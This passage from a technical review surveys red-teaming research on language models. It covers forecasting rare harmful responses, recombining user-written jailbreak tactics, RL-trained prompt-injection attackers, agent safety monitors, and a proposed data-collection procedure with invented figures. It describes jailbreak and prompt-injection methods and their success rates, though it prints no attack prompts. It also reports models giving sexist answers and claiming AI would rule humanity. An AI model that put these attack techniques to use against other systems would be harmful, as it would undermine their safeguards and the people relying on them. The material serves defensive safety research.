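Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Like the coverage profile, it describes the tail of a distribution instead of its average. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score

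ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and look at the share of queries that exceed each score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the logarithm of this share falls in a roughly straight line among the highest scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of probabilities, the line means that

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants from the fit.

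In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, Q(100) might be 1 in a million and Q(1,000) 1 in 10,000. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the formula predicts that each further tenfold increase in n will reduce it by a third of its current value.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that one query reaches | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
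| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

The test would probably show no failures. But among 100,000 queries, about one would produce the harmful response once in every 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written queries for each. They made forecasts from at most 1,000 queries and checked them against the rest. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives their average errors as factors, converted from orders of magnitude.

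| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line fitted to highest ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 test queries | 20 times | 300 times |

The forecasts for the worst query came within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which measured elicitation probabilities by sampling real responses, the typical error was a factor of 1.5.

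These results cover increases of up to about three orders of magnitude, while going from 10,000 tests to 100 million queries would be an increase of four. The test queries also came from the same source as the larger sample. Jones and colleagues did not study people who change their requests in response to the model, as attackers do.

### How RARETRAP reaches the tail

Teams can't easily compare their forecasts if each uses its own collection of queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines a distribution of prompts mathematically so that anyone can use the same one. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models.

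To make a prompt, RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed transformation turns them into 40 points in the token embedding space of a second model, the surrogate, and the software replaces each point with the nearest token. The resulting text, which need not form a sentence, goes to the model under test. The reference prompt distribution is how often this procedure produces each prompt.

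RARETRAP then works its way into the tail in stages. It starts with 1,000 prompts, scores the responses for severity, and keeps the 100 most severe. Small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts produce new ones, and the software accepts a change only if the response is still at least as severe as the weakest of the 100. Once it has 1,000 prompts again, it repeats the process. Each stage covers about a tenth of the probability of the one before, so the final estimate is

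p ≈ 0.1^s · m / 1,000

where s is the number of times the software narrowed the group and m is the number of final prompts that reach the target. In one test of Qwen3-14B, s was 3 and m was 410, which gives 0.041 percent. This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of ordinary samples would contain only one or two cases on average.

Eshra and colleagues measured responses of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition, both of which waste computing power. They tested ten models with public parameters for both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long responses only. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the probability of a 20,000-token response among the ten models ranged from 0.13 percent for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100 percent for Phi-4-reasoning. It was 1.3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 0.034 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at the highest reasoning effort tested.

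The results changed a lot when a different surrogate supplied the embeddings.

| Model | 20,000-token responses, own embeddings | 20,000-token responses, Qwen3-0.6B embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

These differences come mostly from the surrogates rather than from measurement error. Each surrogate arranges its tokens differently, so the same random numbers lead to different prompts, and the two columns measure different things. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the figures as rates in public use. A fixed surrogate still allows a fair comparison between models on one set of prompts.

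In the four cases where RARETRAP was compared with ordinary sampling, the average estimates agreed. The comparison did not cover much smaller probabilities, where ordinary sampling would require too many samples.

Nobody has yet shown that the method works for harmful content. It needs a score that rises gradually towards the target, which a harmful-or-not label would not provide. A request for a cruel limerick would also be extremely rare among strings of 40 loosely related tokens, so a developer would probably need a reference distribution of meaningful requests instead. The estimates would also depend on that choice.

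### Whether alignment must leave harmful responses possible

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue on statistical grounds that safety training leaves harmful responses within an attacker's reach. They divide every prompt into a concept, such as an insulting limerick about a colleague, and a query, which is the way of asking for it. Their argument rests on three main assumptions:

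- The concept alone determines which responses are possible, and the query changes only their probabilities.
- After safety training, the model still gives meaningful responses, and the harmful ones it learned in pre-training remain possible.
- By changing the query, an attacker can shift the response probabilities by up to a limited amount, ε.

The second assumption already includes the claim that some probability of a harmful response remains. Su and colleagues support this claim with earlier experiments in which researchers got harmful responses from trained models just by changing the sampling settings. They also point to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, because the best policy under that penalty never reduces a possible response's probability to zero.

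Their theorem says that an attack succeeds if it raises the total probability of harmful responses to a chosen threshold. For a model drawn at random from those that training might produce, the chance that a successful attack exists is at least

1 − γ · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of possible responses, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a increases with the share of possible responses that are harmful. The factor γ measures how concentrated trained models are in the region the attacker cannot reach, relative to an even spread over all possible policies.

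For a concept with 10,001 possible responses, about 200 of them harmful, and a threshold of 1 percent, a is about 10. If γ is 1, an attack is practically certain to exist, even when ε is zero. But if training reliably produces models that give one particular refusal at least half the time, γ can be extremely large, because such policies make up only 1 part in 2^10,000 of all possible policies. The lower bound then falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore shows that attacks are unavoidable for models that training has barely concentrated on safe responses, but it doesn't show this for every model.

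### When a remaining probability matters

Su and colleagues acknowledge that training can push the probability of a harmful response close to zero. How close determines whether the response is a practical problem. In the earlier three-response example, the best policy with β at 0.1 gives the rare harmful response about 4.5 times in a million, or about 450 times in 100 million such requests. With β at 0.02, the probability is about 2 in 10^23, so the response would probably never appear even if people sent 100 million such requests every day for the age of the universe.

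How small the probability must be also depends on the harm and on who is prompting the model. A developer might tolerate 450 cruel limericks but not 450 sets of usable weapon instructions. A probability of 1 in 10,000 offers little protection against someone who can automate 10,000 attempts.

Su and colleagues' remedy changes the size of the probabilities. During training, they computed the reference probabilities for harmful prompts with an added instruction to respond ethically. Compared with ordinary DPO, this lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0 to 37.0 percent on HarmBench and from 28.4 to 20.9 percent on 100 AdvBench requests. The instruction makes harmful responses less likely but not impossible, so the gain doesn't depend on their probability reaching zero.

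### Choosing where to look

These estimates are most useful for comparing areas that a red team could already search. Suppose two categories of harm each produce no failures in 1,000 tests, and the worst query in each has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Q(100) is 1 in a million in the first category, as in the earlier table, and 1 in 20,000 in the second. Among 100,000 queries, the worst is forecast to have an elicitation probability of 1.7 percent in the first category but only about 0.03 percent in the second, so the first deserves more of the team's time.

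Forecasts can also help a team choose between attackers. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between generating many queries with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one. They chose correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the more common answer. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79 percent of the time.

Red-team failures are a less reliable guide than ordinary conversations to what the public will see. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half between releases, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time using ordinary conversations, but only 54 percent of the time using prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. Such prompts may still be valuable for training, but they don't represent ordinary use well.

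A team can't use any of these estimates to find harms that the scoring rule doesn't detect, or prompts that the query distribution never produces. If the test queries contain no Welsh, a low forecast is no reason to skip Welsh. Importance sampling and RARETRAP do at least produce examples along with their estimates, and a collector can read those examples to see what the failures have in common.

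## Collecting data that reach further

A red team can use estimates of rare failures to find neglected areas, but it still has to fill those areas with useful examples. Researchers have tried reusing attacks from the public, varying requests written by a model, searching from written rules, and training attackers to look for new attacks. Most of these methods find requests that the dataset is missing. They do less to cover harmful responses that a model rarely gives, and the refusals usually have to come from another source.

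### Recombining attacks that users wrote

Members of the public try tactics that a small red team might never think of. For *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) gathered these tactics from two public archives of chatbot conversations. They started with requests that a moderation tool had flagged, then kept the roughly 16,850 that also drew a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. They labelled the tactics in about 200 of these by hand and had GPT-4 label the rest. After merging duplicates, they had 5,688 distinct tactics. Each request used 6.3 tactics on average, compared with 1.8 in a sample of Anthropic's collection.

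A language model then rewrote plain harmful requests, using a few randomly chosen tactics each time. Against Vicuna 7B, this succeeded on 93 percent of requests, about the same as the 94 percent for PAIR, an older attack program. When each method had 30 attempts to find up to five distinct successful attacks, the average success rate was 88 percent for the recombined tactics and 60 percent for PAIR.

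The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples. They include plain harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and disguised versions of both. To see what each part contributed, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of the dataset.

| Safety examples added | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
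|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training a model to refuse plain requests did little to make it refuse disguised ones. Training it to refuse disguised requests transferred better to plain ones, but the model still answered a fifth of the plain requests.

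Leaving out the harmless examples made the model refuse more than half of the disguised harmless requests. A developer who tested over-refusal only with XSTest, whose prompts are plainly worded, would have missed this problem. The model trained only on harmful examples refused 10.0 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, barely more than the 8.8 percent refused by the model trained on all four kinds of examples.

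The disguised test requests came from the same process as the training data, which makes the near-perfect results less impressive. On DAN, a separate collection of attacks, adding all four kinds of example cut the attacks' success rate from 66.0 to 14.0 percent, while adding existing public safety data instead cut it to 27.3 percent.

WildTeaming mainly fills gaps in how people ask. GPT-4 wrote the underlying harmful requests from a list of 13 risk categories, so recombining tactics adds no new subjects. The first filters also removed attacks that the moderation tool didn't detect.

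### Varying wording, subject and disguise

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to widen the range of subjects as well. They had an uncensored model invent a scenario for each of 14 categories of harm. The model inferred a character from each scenario, invented other people connected to that character, and wrote harmful requests that each of them might make. The connected characters were meant to lead the model beyond the original categories. Filters removed harmless and near-duplicate requests. For each remaining request, GPT-4o-mini wrote a response that declined, explained the problem and offered a legitimate alternative.

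This produced a more even spread of subjects. When Wu and colleagues sorted the requests into 100 finer categories, the entropy was 6.21 bits, the same as if the requests were spread evenly over 74 categories. The entropy of Anthropic's collection was 5.51 bits, equivalent to about 46 categories.

A second version of the dataset adds six known types of disguise and keeps a disguised request only if it got past Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned that model separately on 3,000 examples from this version and from each of six other datasets. Averaged over seven tests, the attack success rate was 38 percent before training, 7.3 percent after training on TRIDENT, and 10.4 percent after training on WildJailbreak's requests, the next best. One of the seven tests consisted of TRIDENT's own prompts, but leaving it out does not change the order. The responses to WildJailbreak's requests came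 from the same GPT-4o-mini procedure as TRIDENT's, so the difference comes from the requests.

Wu and colleagues also varied one kind of diversity at a time. They made two sets with less varied wording, one by rewriting the requests in simpler vocabulary and the other by picking requests that resembled each other. Average attack success was about 19 percent with either set and 12 percent with the original. The rewritten set is better evidence that wording matters, because picking similar requests probably narrowed the subjects too.

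They compared a model trained on two of the 14 subject categories with one trained on all of them. The model trained on two did slightly better on those two and worse on the others. It still improved on categories it had not trained on, so training on some subjects helped with others, though less than examples from those other subjects would have.

Varying the disguises had the largest effect, but how much it helped depended on the test. The table compares training on one type of disguise with training on all six. Two sets had only one type each, and the types were different, so each cell in the third column gives two results.

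| Test | Attack success before training | After training on one type | After training on six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, disguised with one of the six types | 44% | 49% and 36% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% and 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% and 24% | 19% |

Only the varied dataset contained the type of disguise used in the AdvBench test, so most of that gain probably comes from having seen the disguise in training. On DAN and JailbreakV, which come from other researchers, the advantage over the better narrow set was only 5 or 6 percentage points. That is a more realistic estimate of how much the extra variety helps against new attacks. These comparisons don't measure how often the models refused harmless requests that look harmful.

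### Searching from written policies

A list of example harms goes out of date whenever a developer changes its rules. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead gives an attacker model a written policy, such as a definition of privacy violations, and has it write thousands of prompts that might lead to a violation. The attacker gets no list of tactics. The attacked model answers each prompt five times, and the prompt counts as successful only if a classifier labels all five responses harmful.

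That rule makes the successes reliable but excludes rare failures. A prompt that draws a harmful response 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of passing. If it draws one 50 percent of the time, the chance is 3 percent, and if 10 percent of the time, 1 in 100,000. The search therefore finds requests missing from the dataset that the model usually complies with, and samples of its responses to those requests are the least likely to contain a refusal.

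Hu and colleagues consider a policy covered if more than a tenth of the prompts succeed after near-duplicates are removed. They also count topic clusters among up to 1,000 successes per policy, because a thousand attacks about fraud alone could make a policy on non-violent crime look covered.

| Attacker | Policies covered, out of 14 | Attack success | Topic clusters per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
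| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 |
| Trained on its successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 |
| Trained on its successes after removing similar ones | 12 | 52.5% | 346 |

Training the attacker on its own successes more than doubled its success rate but slightly reduced the number of topics. Removing similar examples before training nearly doubled the number of topics but lowered the success rate by 3.7 percentage points. This is a simple way to counter the loss of variety described earlier, since it changes only which successes the attacker learns from.

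The effect on a trained model was smaller. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model for two rounds to refuse the attacks they had found. The refusals used for training seem to have come from adding a safety instruction to the prompt. The untrained attacker's success rate fell from 21.1 to 13.7 percent. The success rate of an attacker retrained in each round fell from 48.4 to 39.4 percent, and that attacker still found more than 300 topic clusters per policy. Many ways to break the model remained after two rounds, and these figures don't show whether the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

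### Searching for ordinary requests that go wrong

Models sometimes give harmful responses to requests that don't look like attacks. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of such requests, each described in a few plain sentences. One category consists of commands to list funny names for women's courses, which Claude Sonnet 4 often answered with sexist stereotypes. Another consists of requests in Chinese for a timeline of technology over hundreds or thousands of years. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes answered these by saying that AI would come to rule humanity.

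The search uses one model to propose categories and another to write realistic requests within them. A scoring model rates how badly each response breaks a chosen principle, such as not being sexist, and a filter gives low scores to requests that ask for bad behaviour outright. Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of finding high-scoring categories. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. In the second, a language model describes what the worst cases found so far have in common and tries variations on that description. Across seven models and 12 principles, both methods found categories that led to worse violations than those found by random sampling with the same number of requests. Both are therefore useful for finding the rare failures described earlier, which a small random test would probably miss.

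Nobody has measured what training on these categories does, though Rahn and colleagues hope that developers will use them to target training data. Refusals would often be the wrong training target. A person who asks for funny course names should get them without the stereotypes, and a model that learned to decline would fail to provide them.

### Training attackers against many models

OpenAI has tried to keep attackers varied by changing the models they attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning while the models it attacks are trained to resist. Most of the attacker's training is on prompt injection, but some is on getting past refusals.

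In Wallace and colleagues' preliminary experiments with a single attacked model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, even though the attacked model was learning too. Attackers trained against models that did not change were more likely to do this, and they did worse against models they had not trained on. To address the narrowing, Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against many models with different weaknesses, so that no single strategy worked well against all of them.

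As evidence, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried the attacks that succeeded on one model against the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each model. This doesn't measure variety directly, because an attacker could use one narrow strategy on each model and still produce attacks that fail on the others. Wallace and colleagues give no figure for how much variety the single-model attackers lost or how much the larger group restored.

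In a smaller experiment on direct prompt injection, they also trained the models being attacked. Models trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, keeping some data for testing. It trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also withheld one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and all tasks in which the model works as a coding agent. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of the attacks in these tests. In a separate exercise modelled on a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. Earlier models had done worse, but they differed from GPT-5.6 in other ways and had trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of GPT-Red's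 final version.

Few developers could copy the whole approach, since GPT-Red used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Attacking several existing models instead of one takes much less computing power than GPT-Red did.

### Rewarding strategies not yet on the list

The prompt-injection experiments on Qwen3-4B discussed earlier rewarded unfamiliar strategies but had no version without that reward, so they couldn't show how much it helped. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an attacker that has such a reward with two that don't.

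As in the earlier experiments, one model summarises each successful attack and another judges how well known strategies explain it. The summaries leave out details such as names and account numbers, and the software reduces them to a short list of basic strategies, which can occur in combination. If E is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, the reward for variety is

success · (1 − E)

where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise. An attack that fails earns nothing for being unusual. The software updates the list at regular intervals and keeps the old strategies on it, so the attacker can't earn the reward by returning to something it tried earlier.

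He and colleagues trained all three attackers on the same 560 tasks, then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B on each attacker's successful attacks. They tested the copies on 40 tasks from another benchmark. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of three attacks that were not in the training data. The last column gives the percentage of harmless tasks the copies completed after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 61.9 percent before.

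| Attacker | Training tasks broken | Attacks collected | Attack success after reinforcement learning | Attack success after supervised fine-tuning | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 49.5% |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 53.6% |
| PIPETTE | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 58.8% |

PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, but the model trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks was easier to break than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data also led to worse results in both comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B. The number of successful attacks in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for training.

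Training on PIPETTE's data led to the lowest attack success in all four comparisons. It also reduced performance on harmless tasks less than training on the other attackers' data. On Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 40.2 percent to about 16 percent with the other attackers' data, but only to 29.9 percent with PIPETTE's.

The gap between 27.5 and 20.0 percent is only three of the 40 test tasks. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks and sampled them differently, and He and colleagues did not rerun it without the variety reward. However, a separate measurement supports their explanation. They checked how well the strategies found by each attacker explained a set of attacks from other researchers. For Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.20 with RL-Hammer and did not rise with PISmith, but reached about 0.60 with PIPETTE.

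### Adding violations that rarely occur

Sometimes a developer already knows what a dataset is missing. For example, recordings of AI agents at work contain few cases where another agent or a stored memory leads an agent to break the rules, so collecting more recordings would add such cases only slowly.

In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes and can let it through, ask a question or block it. Each violation in the training data has labels for the rule broken, the agent's mistake, the resulting harm and the source of the pressure. Before each round of collection, the software looks for categories that have too few examples or where the monitor makes mistakes. Language models playing different specialists then write new tasks for these categories, and a reviewer model checks the results.

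The four labels have 12, 10, 10 and 8 possible values, which makes 9,600 combinations. Not all of them make sense, but a developer could hardly collect examples for all the plausible ones. Gu and colleagues instead target categories that have few examples.

Every unsafe example has a harmless counterpart with the same goal and opening steps but one different detail, such as who receives a file or whether the agent has permission to send it. A monitor can't tell the two apart by looking for sensitive files, since both contain them.

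Gu and colleagues report that, with these examples added, the monitor missed a smaller share of violations and left a larger share of safe tasks alone. The smaller of two monitors then missed 27.6 percent of unsafe recordings and left 80.0 percent of safe ones alone. Adding the examples also made the dataset larger, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from filling gaps and how much from having more data. The agents themselves were not trained, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusals.

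They also tested the monitor on 327 pairs of safe and unsafe recordings of the same task. The original model judged both recordings correctly in 36 percent of pairs and flagged both in 55 percent. The finished monitor judged both correctly in 76 percent and flagged both in 17 percent. Greater caution alone can't produce this improvement, because a monitor that flags everything gets every pair wrong. The same score would work for refusals, with a pair counted as correct only if the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one.

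### A collection procedure

A developer with limited resources can combine these findings into a procedure. None of the researchers tested the whole procedure, and some steps have much better support than others.

Suppose a developer can afford 20,000 model responses, and its staff have time to write or check 1,000 texts. It is concerned about four harms (harassment, fraud, dangerous instructions and encouragement of self-harm) in English, Spanish and Welsh. Requests can be plain or disguised, which makes 24 regions. Defining the regions before collection shows which are empty, and TRIDENT's results suggest that adding examples on neglected subjects helps. But no experiment shows that these divisions are better than others, so choosing them is a matter of judgement, and any harm the developer forgets will be missing from both the training data and the test. A search for natural categories,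 like the one by Rahn and colleagues, could suggest additions.

Next, the developer withholds some regions from training to use as tests. These are all six regions that involve fraud, and disguised Welsh requests about the other three harms. The fraud regions test whether refusals carry over to an unfamiliar subject, while the disguised Welsh regions test a new combination of familiar parts, because training still includes plain Welsh requests and disguised requests in the other languages. Someone who did not write the training requests should write the test requests, since TRIDENT's advantage was smaller on outside tests. Choosing which regions to withhold is again a judgement, but the developer can't tell whether refusals carry over without withholding some.

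| Step | Model responses | Texts people write or check |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 24 regions before and after training | 4,800 | 360 |
| Look for weaknesses in the 15 training regions | 3,000 | 0 |
| Collect data in three rounds | 12,000 | 640 |

The tests use 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones per region, with one response to each before and after training. To look for weaknesses, the developer samples ten responses to each of 20 requests in every training region. Suppose five regions produce no harmful responses and the other ten produce some. The developer concentrates on those ten but keeps some refusals from the other five so that training doesn't weaken refusals there. In each of those five regions, 200 responses without a failure put the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses at about 1.5 percent at best, and the bound is higher because the requests are similar.

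Each round then uses 40 new requests in each of the ten regions, with ten responses per request sampled from the current model. The developer trains the model after each round, before sampling for the next. Experiments on ordinary tasks support sampling from the current model, and Active Attacks and GPT-Red support retraining the attacked model as collection continues. The choice of three rounds is a judgement based on the budget. The developer should favour attacks that earlier strategies don't explain, as PIPETTE does, and could try the requests on one or two other models to find different weaknesses.

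### Writing the missing refusals

If the ten responses include a good refusal, the developer can use it. The earlier experiments moderately support using a model's own wording, at least where the model already refuses some of the time. If 150 of the 400 requests in the first round produce no refusal, staff write a specific refusal for each of those requests. It is still unclear how long such refusals last.

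If training raises the refusal rate on similar requests to 20 percent, ten responses to a request will include at least one refusal 89 percent of the time. Only about 16 of 150 such requests in the second round would then need a written refusal. But if the model always refuses some requests and never refuses the others, the same 20 percent average would leave 120 that need one. The developer should therefore count the requests without a refusal as well as calculate the average.

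Every harmful request also gets a harmless partner that differs in one important detail. A request for a cruel limerick about a colleague could go with a request for an affectionate one, and a disguised request should have a partner in the same disguise. This step has the best evidence of any. Harmless examples sharply reduced over-refusal in WildTeaming, and closely matched pairs did so in the political experiment. The one-to-one ratio is convenient but unproven. In the more favourable case, staff have time to check about 150 pairs per round, which should catch systematic mistakes such as innocent medical questions included as harmful requests.

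### Reporting how far the refusals reach

The developer reports the results according to how far the test requests are from the training data. The figures below are invented.

| Test requests | Harmful refused, before and after | Harmless refused, before and after | Distance between the curves, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requests in the training regions | 62% → 95% | 3% → 5% | 2.19 → 3.29 |
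| Disguised Welsh | 55% → 84% | 3% → 9% | 2.01 → 2.34 |
| Fraud | 58% → 71% | 4% → 16% | 1.95 → 1.55 |

The last column uses the signal-detection calculation from earlier, where a larger distance means the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The model improved a great deal in the training regions and a little on disguised Welsh requests. For fraud, it refused more harmful requests but became worse at telling them from harmless ones, so the extra refusals came from caution. All three results would have looked like progress from the refusal rates alone.

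There is good evidence that refusals often weaken with distance, which is a reason to report the groups separately. It is less clear how to measure distance. Counting a request's new features is easy to explain, but a model may represent fraud as very similar to harassment, so the developer could add a measure based on the model's internal representations. The 50 harmful requests per region are too few to compare individual regions closely, because at a refusal rate of 90 percent the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Pooling the six fraud regions gives 300 requests and a margin of about 5 points at the observed rate, or somewhat more if the requests resemble each other.

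Given these results, the developer should add fraud requests to the training data before release, along with plenty of harmless questions about topics such as bank security and scams. The fraud requests used in the test should stay out of training. But once the model has trained on other fraud requests, the test no longer measures how it handles an unfamiliar subject, so the next round of testing needs a different subject.
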